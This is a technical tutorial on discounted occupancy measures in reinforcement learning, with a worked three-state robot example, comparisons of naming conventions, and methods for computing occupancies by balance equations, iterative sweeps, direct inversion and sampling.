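# Discounted occupancy measures in reinforcement learning and their use in explaining agent behaviour

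## Agents, policies and discounted reward

A discounted occupancy measure gives the average number of times an agent will visit each state of its environment, with later visits counting for less. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Theorists use the measure routinely. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that every discounted expectation in the survey can be written in terms of it. The measure is also used to explain what trained agents do. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, relies on visit frequencies that "characterize the whereabouts of an agent" before and after it changes its way of acting. Both uses need some concepts from the theory of sequential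 decisions, which goes back to the operations research of the 1950s.

### The decision problem

The standard model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the agent is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, and the next state then follows by chance, with transition probabilities

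p(s′ | s, a) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The agent also collects a reward on each step, a number r(s, a) that may be negative.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Whether this holds depends largely on what the description of a state includes. A delivery robot with a failing battery breaks the rule if its state is only its location, because two robots in the same corridor with different amounts of charge may have different prospects. The rule holds again if the state also includes the remaining charge.

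Authors define reward as a function of different variables. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it on the state, the action and the next state, and uses the shorter r(s, a) interchangeably. The two forms give the same expected total when r(s, a) is the average reward over the possible next states. In small examples, a reward r(s) that depends only on the current state is often enough.

A run also has to begin somewhere. The start distribution μ gives the probability of each first state:

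μ(s) = Pr(s₀ = s).

*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists the start distribution as part of the MDP. Other works introduce it only when averaging over starting states.

Here is a decision problem small enough to work through by hand. A robot moves between a hall (H), a workshop (W) and a dock (D). Every run starts in the hall, so μ(H) = 1. From the hall the robot always goes to the workshop. In the workshop it has two actions, to go on to the dock or to go back to the hall. Once in the dock it stays there for ever. The reward for each step is r(H) = 0 in the hall, r(W) = −1 in the workshop and r(D) = 1 in the dock.

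### Policies, and why a fixed policy gives a Markov chain

What the robot does in the workshop is up to its policy. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state:

π(a | s) = Pr(aₜ = a | sₜ = s).

Under policy A, the robot moves from the workshop to the dock with probability 1/2 and back to the hall with probability 1/2. In the hall and the dock, the robot has only one available action.

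Fixing the policy removes every decision from the problem. All that remains is chance, and the two sources of chance (the policy's own coin-tossing and the environment's response) combine into one probability for each pair of states:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a).

These numbers form the transition matrix P. In the matrix for policy A below, each row is the state the robot leaves and each column is the state it enters.

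| From | to H | to W | to D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A process that moves from state to state in this way, with probabilities that depend only on its current state, is a Markov chain. The rewards also reduce to one number per state. Rawat does this for a machine that is either good or worn. Keeping a good machine gives a reward of 1 and wears it out half the time, keeping a worn one gives 0.2, and replacing either gives −0.5 and a good machine on the next step. Under the policy "keep it while good, replace it when worn", the action not chosen in each state drops out, leaving two rows of probabilities, (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), and two rewards, 1 and −0.5.

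P lets us compute the next state probabilities from the current ones without considering actions. If the column xₜ lists the probability of each state at time t, then xₜ₊₁ = Pᵀxₜ, where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. The robot is in the hall at time 0 and in the workshop at time 1, both with probability 1. At time 2 it is equally likely to be in the hall or the dock.

All this requires the policy to look only at the current state. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) calls such a policy Markovian and describes it as memoryless, while pointing out that practice often involves more complicated ones, such as ensembles of policies or policies that change while the agent is running. Suppose the robot went back to the hall after its first visit to the workshop and on to the dock after its second. Its chance of going from W to D would then be 0 on one occasion and 1 on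 the next, and no single row of the matrix could hold both. (Adding the number of earlier visits to the state would repair this, at the price of more states.)

### Discounting and return

The robot earns 1 on every step in the dock and never leaves it. Its total reward is therefore infinite, however long it first dawdled in the workshop, and an infinite total is no use for telling a good run from a bad one. Discounting fixes this. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to just under 1, multiplies the weight of a reward once for every step of delay, so that the return of a run is

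G = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ).

The robot has γ = 0.9, so the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, and they add up to 1/(1−γ) = 10. Every reward in the example is between −1 and 1, so every run's return is between −10 and 10. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* gives bounded returns as the reason for taking γ below 1 when a run has no end. When runs stop after a fixed number of steps, γ is usually set to 1.

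*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. It is a rough guide to how far ahead rewards still count: about 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 100 at γ = 0.99. The weight falls gradually, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away still has about 35% of the weight of an immediate reward. Discounting at γ = 0.9 gives the same expected total as leaving rewards undiscounted but giving each run a one-in-ten chance of ending after every step, because the chance that the run is still going at time t is 0.9ᵗ.

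Returns differ between runs of the same policy. In half of its runs, the robot goes straight from the hall to the workshop to the dock. The workshop then contributes −0.9 to the return and the dock contributes 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, for a total of 7.2. In the other runs, the robot goes back to the hall before reaching the dock, sometimes several times.

| Trips back to the hall | Probability | Return |
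| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 7.20 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4.93 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 3.09 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1.61 |

Each trip back lowers the return because the robot receives another negative reward for a step in the workshop and starts receiving rewards from the dock two steps later. With five or more trips back, the return is negative.

To score a policy and not a single run, one averages over all the runs it can produce. The result is the expected return:

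J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) ], with s₀ drawn from μ and the actions from π.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to maximize this quantity. Chi and colleagues also treat problems with a fixed number of steps, where the objective is the undiscounted sum of rewards, and mention a third kind, where the objective is the average reward per step.

### The value functions V and Q

Expected return depends on where a run begins, and it is often useful to keep the starting points apart. The value function V does so. It gives the expected return of a run that starts in state s and follows π:

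V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) | s₀ = s ].

Its companion Q fixes the first action as well, and leaves every later action to the policy:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ].

Rawat compares this to chess: V scores a position for a given style of play, and Q scores the position together with the move about to be made. The expected return of the policy is V averaged over the start distribution, J = Σₛ μ(s) V(s). (The letters are not standard. Chi and colleagues write ρ for the start distribution, and Rawat writes μ for the policy that produced a set of data.)

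Nobody needs to add up infinitely many terms to find these numbers. Two relations, which *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) states side by side, are enough. The value of a state is the average of its Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. And a Q-value is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)  and  Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

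For the robot under policy A they give three equations:

V(D) = 1 + 0.9 V(D)

V(H) = 0 + 0.9 V(W)

V(W) = −1 + 0.9 × (½ V(D) + ½ V(H))

The first equation gives V(D) = 10. Substituting this and the second equation into the third gives V(W) = 3.5 + 0.405 V(W), so V(W) is about 5.88 and V(H) about 5.29. Since every run starts in the hall, J is also about 5.29. In matrix form, the equations are V = r + γPV. This is linear in V, so one can solve it directly if the policy is fixed and the matrix is known.

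In the workshop the robot has a real choice, and there the Q-values are

Q(W, go to the dock) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

Q(W, go back to the hall) = −1 + 0.9 × 5.29 ≈ 3.76

Their average is 5.88, as it should be. Going to the dock is clearly better, so policy A is not the best policy available. Chi and colleagues cite the standard result that some deterministic policy, one that never chooses actions at random, has the highest value in every state. For the robot, this policy always goes from the workshop to the dock, which raises the value of the hall from 5.29 to 7.2. V and Q are defined for any policy, good or bad, which is useful because an agent with a flawed policy is often the one whose behaviour most needs explaining.

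The numbers also depend on when the reward arrives. The equations above give the state at time 0 full weight. In Lee's formula for the value of a start state, reward comes on arrival in a state, so the starting state earns no reward and the first state after it has full weight. The same robot with the same policy would then have a value of 5.88 in the hall. Anyone comparing figures from different papers first has to check when each paper counts reward.

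### What a list of Q-values leaves out

To understand the robot's behaviour, its owner might ask where it spends its time and how much that affects its return. For example, does it reach the dock quickly, or does it lose many steps going back and forth? How much of its reward does it lose in the workshop?

The Q-values show which action is better in the workshop and by how much, but they don't show where the robot will be later. The 5.29 for the hall combines negative rewards from the workshop with positive rewards from the dock, so it doesn't show how large each of them was. If the dock instead gave a reward of 10 for a single step and then ended the run, every V and every Q in the example would stay the same, even though the robot would spend one step in the dock instead of staying there forever.

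Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) write in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that the Q-function "acts as a bottleneck on the information exposed" because it scores an action without showing which future states produced the score. Lee is also doubtful about explanations that use only an agent's value and policy networks because, in Lee's view, people explain things by asking what would have happened otherwise, and these networks were not designed to support such questions.

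The Q-values don't give the expected visits, but an owner who has the transition matrix for policy A can calculate them directly. Many agents come without such a matrix. Q-learning, for instance, updates a table of Q-values after each step and never builds a model of the transitions. Only the table is left after training, so the owner has to get the visits from another source, such as watching the agent run or keeping a second record while it learns.

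## What a discounted occupancy measures

To find out where the robot spends its time, its owner can follow the state probabilities forward one step at a time. Under policy A they begin like this:

| Time t | Weight 0.9ᵗ | In the hall | In the workshop | In the dock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
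| 4 | 0.656 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

At any one time the robot either is in a given state or isn't, so the probability of being there is also the expected number of visits at that time. The occupancy of a state adds up these numbers over all times, each multiplied by its weight:

ρ(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), with s₀ drawn from μ and the actions from π.

The hall's occupancy is 1 + 0.405 + 0.164 + …, where each term is 0.405 times the one before, so the sum is 1/(1 − 0.405) = 1.68. Every visit to the hall leads to a visit to the workshop one step later, so the workshop's occupancy is 0.9 times the hall's, or 1.51. The robot is always in one of the three places, so their occupancies add up to the sum of the weights, which is 10. That leaves 6.81 for the dock, so ρ = (1.68, 1.51, 6.81) for H, W and D.

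Many authors prefer numbers that add up to 1. The normalised occupancy is

d(s) = (1 − γ) ρ(s),

which for the robot is (0.168, 0.151, 0.681). Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026), in *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*, point out that this makes the measure a probability distribution, since the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ themselves add up to 1. One can read d(s) as the share of the robot's discounted time that it spends in s.

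The same count works for actions. The state–action occupancy ρ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent is in s and takes a there. Under a Markov policy it is simply

ρ(s, a) = ρ(s) π(a | s).

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this by taking the action probability outside the sum over time, which is valid because the policy uses the same probability on every visit. The robot's 1.51 discounted visits to the workshop therefore split evenly, with 0.756 ending in a move to the dock and 0.756 in a move back to the hall. Dividing ρ(s, a) by ρ(s) recovers the policy, except in states the agent never visits, where any choice of action is consistent with the occupancies. Zhang and colleagues use a finer measure that counts triples of state, action and next state. Summing the counts for all triples that share a first state gives that state's ordinary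 occupancy.

### The state in which a run ends

The equivalence between discounting and a fixed chance of stopping gives d a concrete meaning. Suppose someone switches the robot off with probability 1 − γ after every step, regardless of what it is doing. The probability that the run lasts until time t and then ends there is (1 − γ)γᵗ. The probability that the robot's final state is s is therefore

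Σₜ (1 − γ)γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s) = d(s).

With γ = 0.9, an owner who comes back after the switch-off finds the robot in the dock about 68% of the time, in the hall 17% and in the workshop 15%. Each unnormalised figure is the average number of visits to a place before the robot stops, with every visit counted in full. For the hall it is 1.68, in a run that lasts ten steps on average.

Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, credit earlier work with observing that the discount factor can serve as the parameter of a "geometrically distributed external killing time". A discounted problem is then a special case of one in which every run eventually reaches a state it can't leave, which they call the cemetery, and there are no further rewards or penalties.

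For the stopping to be "external", its probability can't depend on where the robot is. This rules out a robot whose battery tends to fail in the workshop. Few robots have anyone switching them off at random, either. If an owner knows that one in ten of the runs still going really does end at each step, γ = 0.9 describes the robot's situation. Otherwise somebody chose γ, usually for training, and the occupancies depend on that choice.

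### How far ahead, and starting from where

At γ = 0.5, the same robot with the same policy has d = (0.571, 0.286, 0.143). The hall now has the highest occupancy, and the dock, which had the highest before, has the lowest. The hall and dock have equal occupancy at γ = √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

This happens because half of the total weight now falls on time 0 and a quarter on time 1. The robot spends those two steps in the hall and the workshop under any policy, so the floor plan and the starting point determine three-quarters of the distribution at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the same two steps carry 19% of the weight, and the robot's choices affect much more of the distribution.

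The claim that an agent "tends to visit" a state is incomplete without a discount factor. "The robot tends to be in the dock" is right if the owner is asking about the next ten steps or so, and wrong if the question is about the next two. An explanation should give the horizon along with the state, or show the occupancies at several values of γ. Using only comparisons that hold at every γ doesn't fully solve the problem. The robot visits the hall and the workshop equally often, but the hall has a higher occupancy for every γ below 1 because the robot visits it first.

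"Tends to" also suggests that the agent likes the place, which an occupancy can't establish. The robot loses a point on every step in the workshop but still spends 15% of its discounted time there, because the only way to the dock is through it. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) give a similar warning about models of travel in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. They write that expected visits obey conservation rules like those for traffic in a network, but that this doesn't make occupancy interchangeable with reward or policy.

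Occupancies also depend on the start distribution. If the robot began every run in the workshop, ρ would be (0.76, 1.68, 7.56), and if it began every run in the dock, ρ would be (0, 0, 10). Rawat gives the corresponding figures for the machine that is good or worn, under the policy that keeps it while good and replaces it when worn. The discounted visits are 6.90 to good and 3.10 to worn when the machine starts good, and 6.21 and 3.79 when it starts worn. When runs start in different states, the occupancy is the average of the occupancies for each start state, weighted by μ. If staff began restarting the robot in the dock half the time, the dock's occupancy would rise from 6.81 to 8.40 with no change in the policy.

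The full table, with one row for each possible start state, is the successor representation. *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani, 2021) traces it to Dayan (1993) and notes that researchers have used it to build agents and to explain aspects of animal behaviour and neural activity.

### Similar quantities that give different answers

Several other quantities describe where an agent goes. The values below are for the robot under policy A, with γ = 0.9 where discounting applies.

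| Quantity | Hall | Workshop | Dock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupancy ρ | 1.68 | 1.51 | 6.81 |
| Normalised occupancy d | 0.168 | 0.151 | 0.681 |
| Expected visits without discounting | 2 | 2 | infinite |
| Long-run share of time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of ever visiting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected discount at first visit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.681 |

Undiscounted visits are the most natural thing to count, but their total at the dock is infinite. Piunovskiy and Zhang work with undiscounted totals by leaving the cemetery state out of the count, though they still have to allow for policies whose totals elsewhere are infinite. If the dock is the cemetery, the robot's expected number of visits to each of the other two states is 2. For a robot that always went straight from the workshop to the dock, it would be 1, so even the finite totals vary from one policy to another. Discounted occupancies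 at γ = 0.9 add up to 10 under every policy, so increasing one state's occupancy always reduces the combined occupancy of the others.

A separate problem is that counts from a log weight every step equally. If the owner records runs of 50 steps, the dock will account for about 46 of them, or 92% of the log, compared with 68% of the discounted time. Zhang and colleagues treat sampling transitions from a store of an agent's past experience as a way to estimate averages under the discounted measure. This is correct only if the store or the sampling weights steps in proportion to γᵗ. Uniform sampling gives the fortieth step of a run as much weight as the first.

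The stationary distribution is the long-run share of time spent in each state, without discounting. Sometimes it differs little from the discounted occupancy. Rawat's machine is good for 0.6667 of the time in the long run, and its normalised discounted occupancy of that condition, starting from good at γ = 0.9, is 0.6897. Rawat attributes the gap to discounting, which gives earlier steps more weight. For this machine the discounted share is 1/(1 + γ/2), so it falls from 0.8 at γ = 0.5 towards 0.6667 as γ approaches 1. The gap at 0.9 is small because the machine keeps returning to both conditions, and the one it started in soon has little effect on which one it is in later. The gap is larger for the robot, which passes through the hall and the workshop for a while and then leaves them permanently, so they have a third of its discounted time and none of its long-run time.

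The long-run share of time an agent spends in a state may not exist. If an agent spends 1 step in one room, 10 in another, 100 in the first, 1,000 in the second, and so on, its running share for each room swings between about 9% and 91% for ever. The discounted sum always exists, because its terms shrink at least as fast as γᵗ. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is unichain, meaning that under any fixed deterministic policy the agent can end up circulating for ever in only one group of states. Long-run shares then exist for every policy that depends only on the current state, and they are the same wherever the run began.

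The robot's building does not meet this condition. Under a policy of always going back to the hall, a robot that starts in the hall splits its time equally between the hall and the workshop forever, while one that starts in the dock stays there.

An occupancy is also not the probability of reaching a state. The robot is certain to visit all three of its states, yet their occupancies range from 1.51 to 6.81. States with the same occupancy can also have very different chances of a visit. At γ = 0.9, a room that the agent is sure to enter at time 1 and immediately leaves for good has an occupancy of 0.9. A pit that the agent has a one in ten chance of falling into at time 1, and never gets out of, has an occupancy of 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. Someone worried about losing the agent could not distinguish these two cases from the occupancy alone.

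Moskovitz and colleagues propose a measure for cases where only the first visit matters, such as a forager eating food that doesn't grow back. Their first-occupancy representation is the expected value of γᵗ, where t is the time when the agent first enters a state. It is higher the sooner the agent arrives, and nothing after the first entry changes it. They illustrate the difference with two fixed policies on a small grid. One takes a long route to the goal and then re-enters it repeatedly, while the other gets there fast and never returns. The slow policy has the higher discounted occupancy of the goal and the fast one has the higher first-occupancy score, so which policy an agent would choose depends on the measure it uses.

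For the robot's dock, the first-occupancy score equals the normalised occupancy, 0.681, because the robot never leaves once it has arrived. The two values differ for the hall and the workshop, where the robot may come back. Discounting the robot's average arrival time at the dock, which is 4, would give a slightly lower value, 0.9⁴ = 0.656.

These quantities all count steps, which can differ in duration. Suppose a step in the workshop takes ten minutes and a step anywhere else takes one. Multiplying each occupancy by the duration gives 1.7 minutes for the hall, 15.1 for the workshop and 6.8 for the dock. The workshop now has 64% of the time, compared with 15% of the steps. The discount is still one factor of 0.9 per step, so ten minutes in the workshop reduce the weight of what follows by the same amount as one minute in the hall. If reward should lose value by the minute, the weights need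 to change too. For Rawat's machine, 0.6897 and 0.6667 are also shares of decision steps, and they match shares of calendar time only if those steps come at regular intervals.

### Reconciling the conventions

The name an author uses does not reliably show which quantity they mean. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) uses "occupancy measure" for the unnormalised discounted count, while Colaço Carr and colleagues use it for the undiscounted long-run share. *SEMDICE* (2025) uses "stationary distribution" for the normalised discounted occupancy when γ is below 1 and for the long-run average when γ equals 1. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses "discounted stationary occupancy measure" for the normalised discounted occupancy of states and actions. *An Alternating Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses "occupation measure"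 for an unnormalised quantity, but *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2023) uses it for a probability distribution.

| Source | Name | Discounted? | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* | occupancy measure | yes | 1/(1−γ) |
| *An Alternating Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* | occupation measure | yes | 1/(1−γ) |
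| *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence* | occupation measure | yes | 1 |
| *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* | discounted stationary occupancy measure | yes | 1 |
| *SEMDICE* | stationary distribution | yes, if γ < 1 | 1 |
| Colaço Carr and colleagues | occupancy measure | no | 1 |
| Piunovskiy and Zhang | occupation measure | no | may be infinite |

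Normalising does no harm if readers know about it, because it multiplies every state's occupancy by the same factor. The dock still has about four times the occupancy of the hall. Normalising also helps when comparing discount factors, because the unnormalised total is 10 at γ = 0.9 and only 2 at γ = 0.5. The unnormalised form is more convenient for adding up rewards, and "occupancy" below means this form unless the word "normalised" appears.

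The other difference is in when counting starts. Some authors number the steps from 1 and weight step n by γⁿ⁻¹, as *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* does. This gives the first state full weight and is the same as counting from time 0. One can also count only arrivals, which suits formulas where reward comes on arrival in a state. The start of a run is not an arrival, so this count, K, begins with the state at time 1 and gives it full weight. It is related to ρ by

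K(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s) = (ρ(s) − μ(s)) / γ.

For the robot, K = (0.76, 1.68, 7.56). The workshop's occupancy is more than twice the hall's, whereas under ρ the hall's is slightly higher. These are also the occupancies ρ would give for a robot that starts in the workshop, because a robot that starts in the hall always goes to the workshop first. K and ρ both add up to 10, so the total doesn't show which convention a table of visits follows. The quickest test is to check a state that the agent starts in and never returns to. Its occupancy should be its start probability under ρ and zero under K.

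### Origins in linear programming

The measure entered the field as part of a method for finding good policies. Operations researchers found they could write a discounted decision problem as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints. The program has one unknown for each state-action pair, and its constraints require visits to each state to equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. *An Alternating Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* still introduces the occupation measure to interpret a variable in such a program.

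Piunovskiy and Zhang trace the modern form of the method to work by Borkar, and say that it has been especially useful for problems with constraints. The robot shows why. Suppose the owner wants to keep its occupancy of the workshop at or below 1.2. In terms of occupancies this is one linear condition, ρ(W) ≤ 1.2. In terms of the policy, with p for the probability of going on to the dock, the same requirement is

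0.9 / (1 − 0.81(1 − p)) ≤ 1.2,

which holds when p is at least about 0.69. With one decision to make, the formula is manageable. With thousands of states the policy version becomes very awkward, while the occupancy version stays a single line.

The word "measure" comes from the same mathematical literature, where states often form a continuum. If a robot's state is its exact position on the floor, its probability of being at any particular point may be zero, and a list of visits per point would then contain only zeros. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* therefore assigns a discounted count to each set of states and actions, much as we assign an area to each region of a map. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) proves that if neither the start nor the transitions put positive probability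 on any single state, every policy's occupancy measure gives each single state a value of zero. When there are finitely many states, as in the robot's building, the measure is just a list of numbers.

Some current work treats the occupancies as the solution to the decision problem and derives the policy from them. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this, and calls a pair of state and state–action occupancies valid if together they satisfy the conservation constraints.

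## Computing and learning occupancies

The robot's building has three places and one real decision, so we could find its occupancies by summing a series by hand. Larger problems need the rule that the linear program uses as a constraint: visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. An owner who knows the transition matrix can use this rule to compute the occupancies to any accuracy. Without the matrix, the owner has to estimate them from experience, and the estimates can be badly wrong for states that the experience doesn't cover.

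### The balance equation

Take one state s′ and separate time 0 from all later times in its occupancy:

ρ(s′) = Pr(s₀ = s′) + Σₜ≥₁ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s′).

The first term is μ(s′). For the rest, an agent that is in s′ at time t must have been in some state s one step earlier, so

Pr(sₜ = s′) = Σₛ Pr(sₜ₋₁ = s) P(s, s′).

Substituting this and taking one factor of γ outside the sum gives

ρ(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ P(s, s′) Σₜ≥₁ γᵗ⁻¹ Pr(sₜ₋₁ = s).

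The inner sum over t starts with the agent's position at time 0 at full weight, so it is just ρ(s). The result is the balance equation:

ρ(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ P(s, s′) ρ(s),  or in matrix form  ρ = μ + γPᵀρ.

For the robot under policy A, this means

ρ(H) = 1 + 0.45 ρ(W)

ρ(W) = 0.9 ρ(H)

ρ(D) = 0.45 ρ(W) + 0.9 ρ(D)

and substitution gives (1.68, 1.51, 6.81) again. The dock is on both sides of its own equation because staying there counts as arriving from there.

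Lee derives a recurrence in the same way, by conditioning on the previous state. Lee's count K starts at time 1, so the start distribution has to move one step before it counts, and the recurrence is K = Pᵀ(μ + γK). (Lee also gives versions that count only the visits before or after a chosen state.)

When runs have a fixed length, occupancies can be computed one time step at a time, without solving an equation. *Occupancy-based Policy Gradient* (Huang and Jiang, 2024) keeps a separate distribution for each time step and computes each one from the distribution before it. In the discounted problem, all the time steps are added into one table, so the unknown ρ appears on both sides of the equation.

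### Solving it by repeated sweeps

One way to solve the balance equation is to guess a table x, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Write this update as

F(x) = μ + γPᵀx.

It works because each update brings any two guesses closer together. Measure the distance between tables x and y by adding up the absolute differences between their entries. Then

Σₛ′ |F(x)(s′) − F(y)(s′)| = γ Σₛ′ | Σₛ P(s, s′) (x(s) − y(s)) |

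≤ γ Σₛ |x(s) − y(s)| Σₛ′ P(s, s′)

= γ Σₛ |x(s) − y(s)|.

The start distribution cancels in the first line. The second line follows from the triangle inequality, and the last holds because the transition probabilities from each state sum to 1.

An update with this property is a contraction. The update leaves any solution of the equation unchanged, so it would also leave the distance between two different solutions unchanged. But it must shrink that distance to at most γ times its size, so ρ is the only solution. After k sweeps from any starting table, the distance to ρ is at most γᵏ times its original value.

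Starting from zero, the sweeps for the robot are:

| Sweep | Hall | Workshop | Dock | Total | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 1.405 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 2.71 | 7.29 |
| 4 | 1.405 | 1.2645 | 0.7695 | 3.439 | 6.561 |
| 66 | 1.681 | 1.513 | 6.797 | 9.990 | 0.0096 |

After k sweeps, the table holds the discounted visits from time steps 0 to k − 1. It omits the discounted visits from all later steps, so the total error is exactly 10 × 0.9ᵏ, which first falls below 0.01 after 66 sweeps. At γ = 0.99, the same accuracy takes 917 sweeps.

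A good first guess reduces the number of sweeps needed. If the robot's chance of going on to the dock rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the new occupancies are (1.48, 1.33, 7.19), which differ from the old ones by only 0.77 in total. Starting from the old occupancies, 42 sweeps are enough to bring the error below 0.01.

In pseudocode:

```
input: transition matrix P, start distribution μ,
       discount factor γ, tolerance ε

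x(s) ← 0 for every state s
repeat
    for every state s′
        y(s′) ← μ(s′) + γ · Σₛ P(s, s′) · x(s)
    change ← Σₛ |y(s) − x(s)|
    x ← y
until γ · change / (1 − γ) < ε
return x
```

The first line of the procedure, which sets the table to zero, must stay outside the loop. In the algorithm printed in Lee's dissertation, that line comes after "repeat", so every pass would start from zero and make the same change. For the robot, the largest change would be 1 on every pass, and the program would never stop for any threshold below 1. This looks like a slip in the printed algorithm, since Lee's convergence proof is for an update that keeps its previous result.

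The error remaining after a sweep can be larger than the change made in that sweep, because many more small changes may follow. At γ = 0.9 it can be nine times as large, so the pseudocode's stopping rule multiplies the change by γ/(1 − γ).

### How this differs from value iteration

Value iteration, the standard sweep method for computing V, repeats V ← r + γPV when the policy is fixed. For the robot, starting from zero, the first two sweeps give (0, −1, 1) and (−0.9, −0.55, 1.9). The hall's value is zero after the first sweep because the robot earns nothing there. The second sweep brings the workshop's penalty back to the hall, and the third brings back the first of the dock's reward. Occupancy sweeps move in the opposite direction, starting with one unit in the hall and carrying it forward to the workshop on the second sweep and the dock on the third.

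The two methods also need different measures of error. A value is an average over next states, so the largest error in any entry shrinks by a factor of γ on each sweep. An occupancy sums arrivals, so errors from several states can add up in one state. If the robot's table is too high by 1 in both the workshop and the dock, the next sweep makes the dock too high by 0.9 × (½ + 1) = 1.35. The largest error has grown from 1 to 1.35, although the total has fallen from 2 to 1.8. Lee's algorithm stops when the largest change is small, a test borrowed from value iteration. With thousands of states, many changes below the threshold could still add up to a large total change.

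### The direct solution

The balance equation is linear, so one can also solve it in a single step. Moving both ρ terms to the left gives (I − γPᵀ)ρ = μ, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

ρ = (I − γPᵀ)⁻¹ μ.

The inverse exists for every γ below 1, because the contraction rules out a second solution. It equals I + γPᵀ + γ²(Pᵀ)² + …, the sum the sweeps build one term at a time. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) uses this inverse, called a resolvent, because it also has a formula for how the occupancies change when the policy changes.

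Solving n equations directly by ordinary elimination takes roughly ⅔n³ operations, or about 700 billion for 10,000 states. But if each state leads to only five others, one sweep takes about 50,000 multiplications, and 66 sweeps take 3.3 million. Methods designed for matrices that are mostly zeros narrow this gap. The direct solution also compares better as γ approaches 1, because the number of sweeps grows while the number of operations for elimination stays the same.

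### Watching the agent run

An owner who doesn't know the transition matrix can estimate ρ by running the agent many times. In each run, a visit to a state at time t adds γᵗ to that state's total, and averaging these totals over the runs gives the estimate. With γ = 0.9, the occupancies of all states sum to 10, and stopping each run after 50 steps leaves out 10 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.05, of that sum.

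The alternative is to end each run with the random switch-off used to define d, and record only the final state. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta et al., 2025) uses a form of this procedure to define samples for training a model of future states. The runs are shorter, but each gives only one observation. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the dock's estimated occupancy is about 0.15 with this method and about 0.05 when counting every visit.

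Counting is unreliable for rare states. If the robot has a one in 10,000 chance per run of falling down the stairs, 1,000 runs will probably contain no falls, and the estimated occupancy of the stairwell will be zero. Counting also requires running the agent under the policy in question, which may be expensive or unsafe.

### The successor representation

Many agents learn from single transitions, as Q-learning does. The balance equation is awkward to use in this way, because it needs all the routes into a state, while an agent observes only where it goes next. The successor representation, with its separate row for each possible starting state, avoids the problem. Write M(s, j) for the expected discounted number of visits to state j in a run that starts in s. Conditioning on the next state instead of the previous one gives

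M(s, j) = 1[s = j] + γ Σₛ′ P(s, s′) M(s′, j),

where 1[s = j] is 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 if they differ.

For a fixed j, this is the equation for V when the reward is 1 in state j and 0 everywhere else. Any method that learns values can therefore learn visits. The most common is temporal-difference learning, which moves an estimate part of the way towards what the latest step suggests. Chi and colleagues give the update for values. With α for the learning rate, it is

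V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α (r(s) + γ V(s′)).

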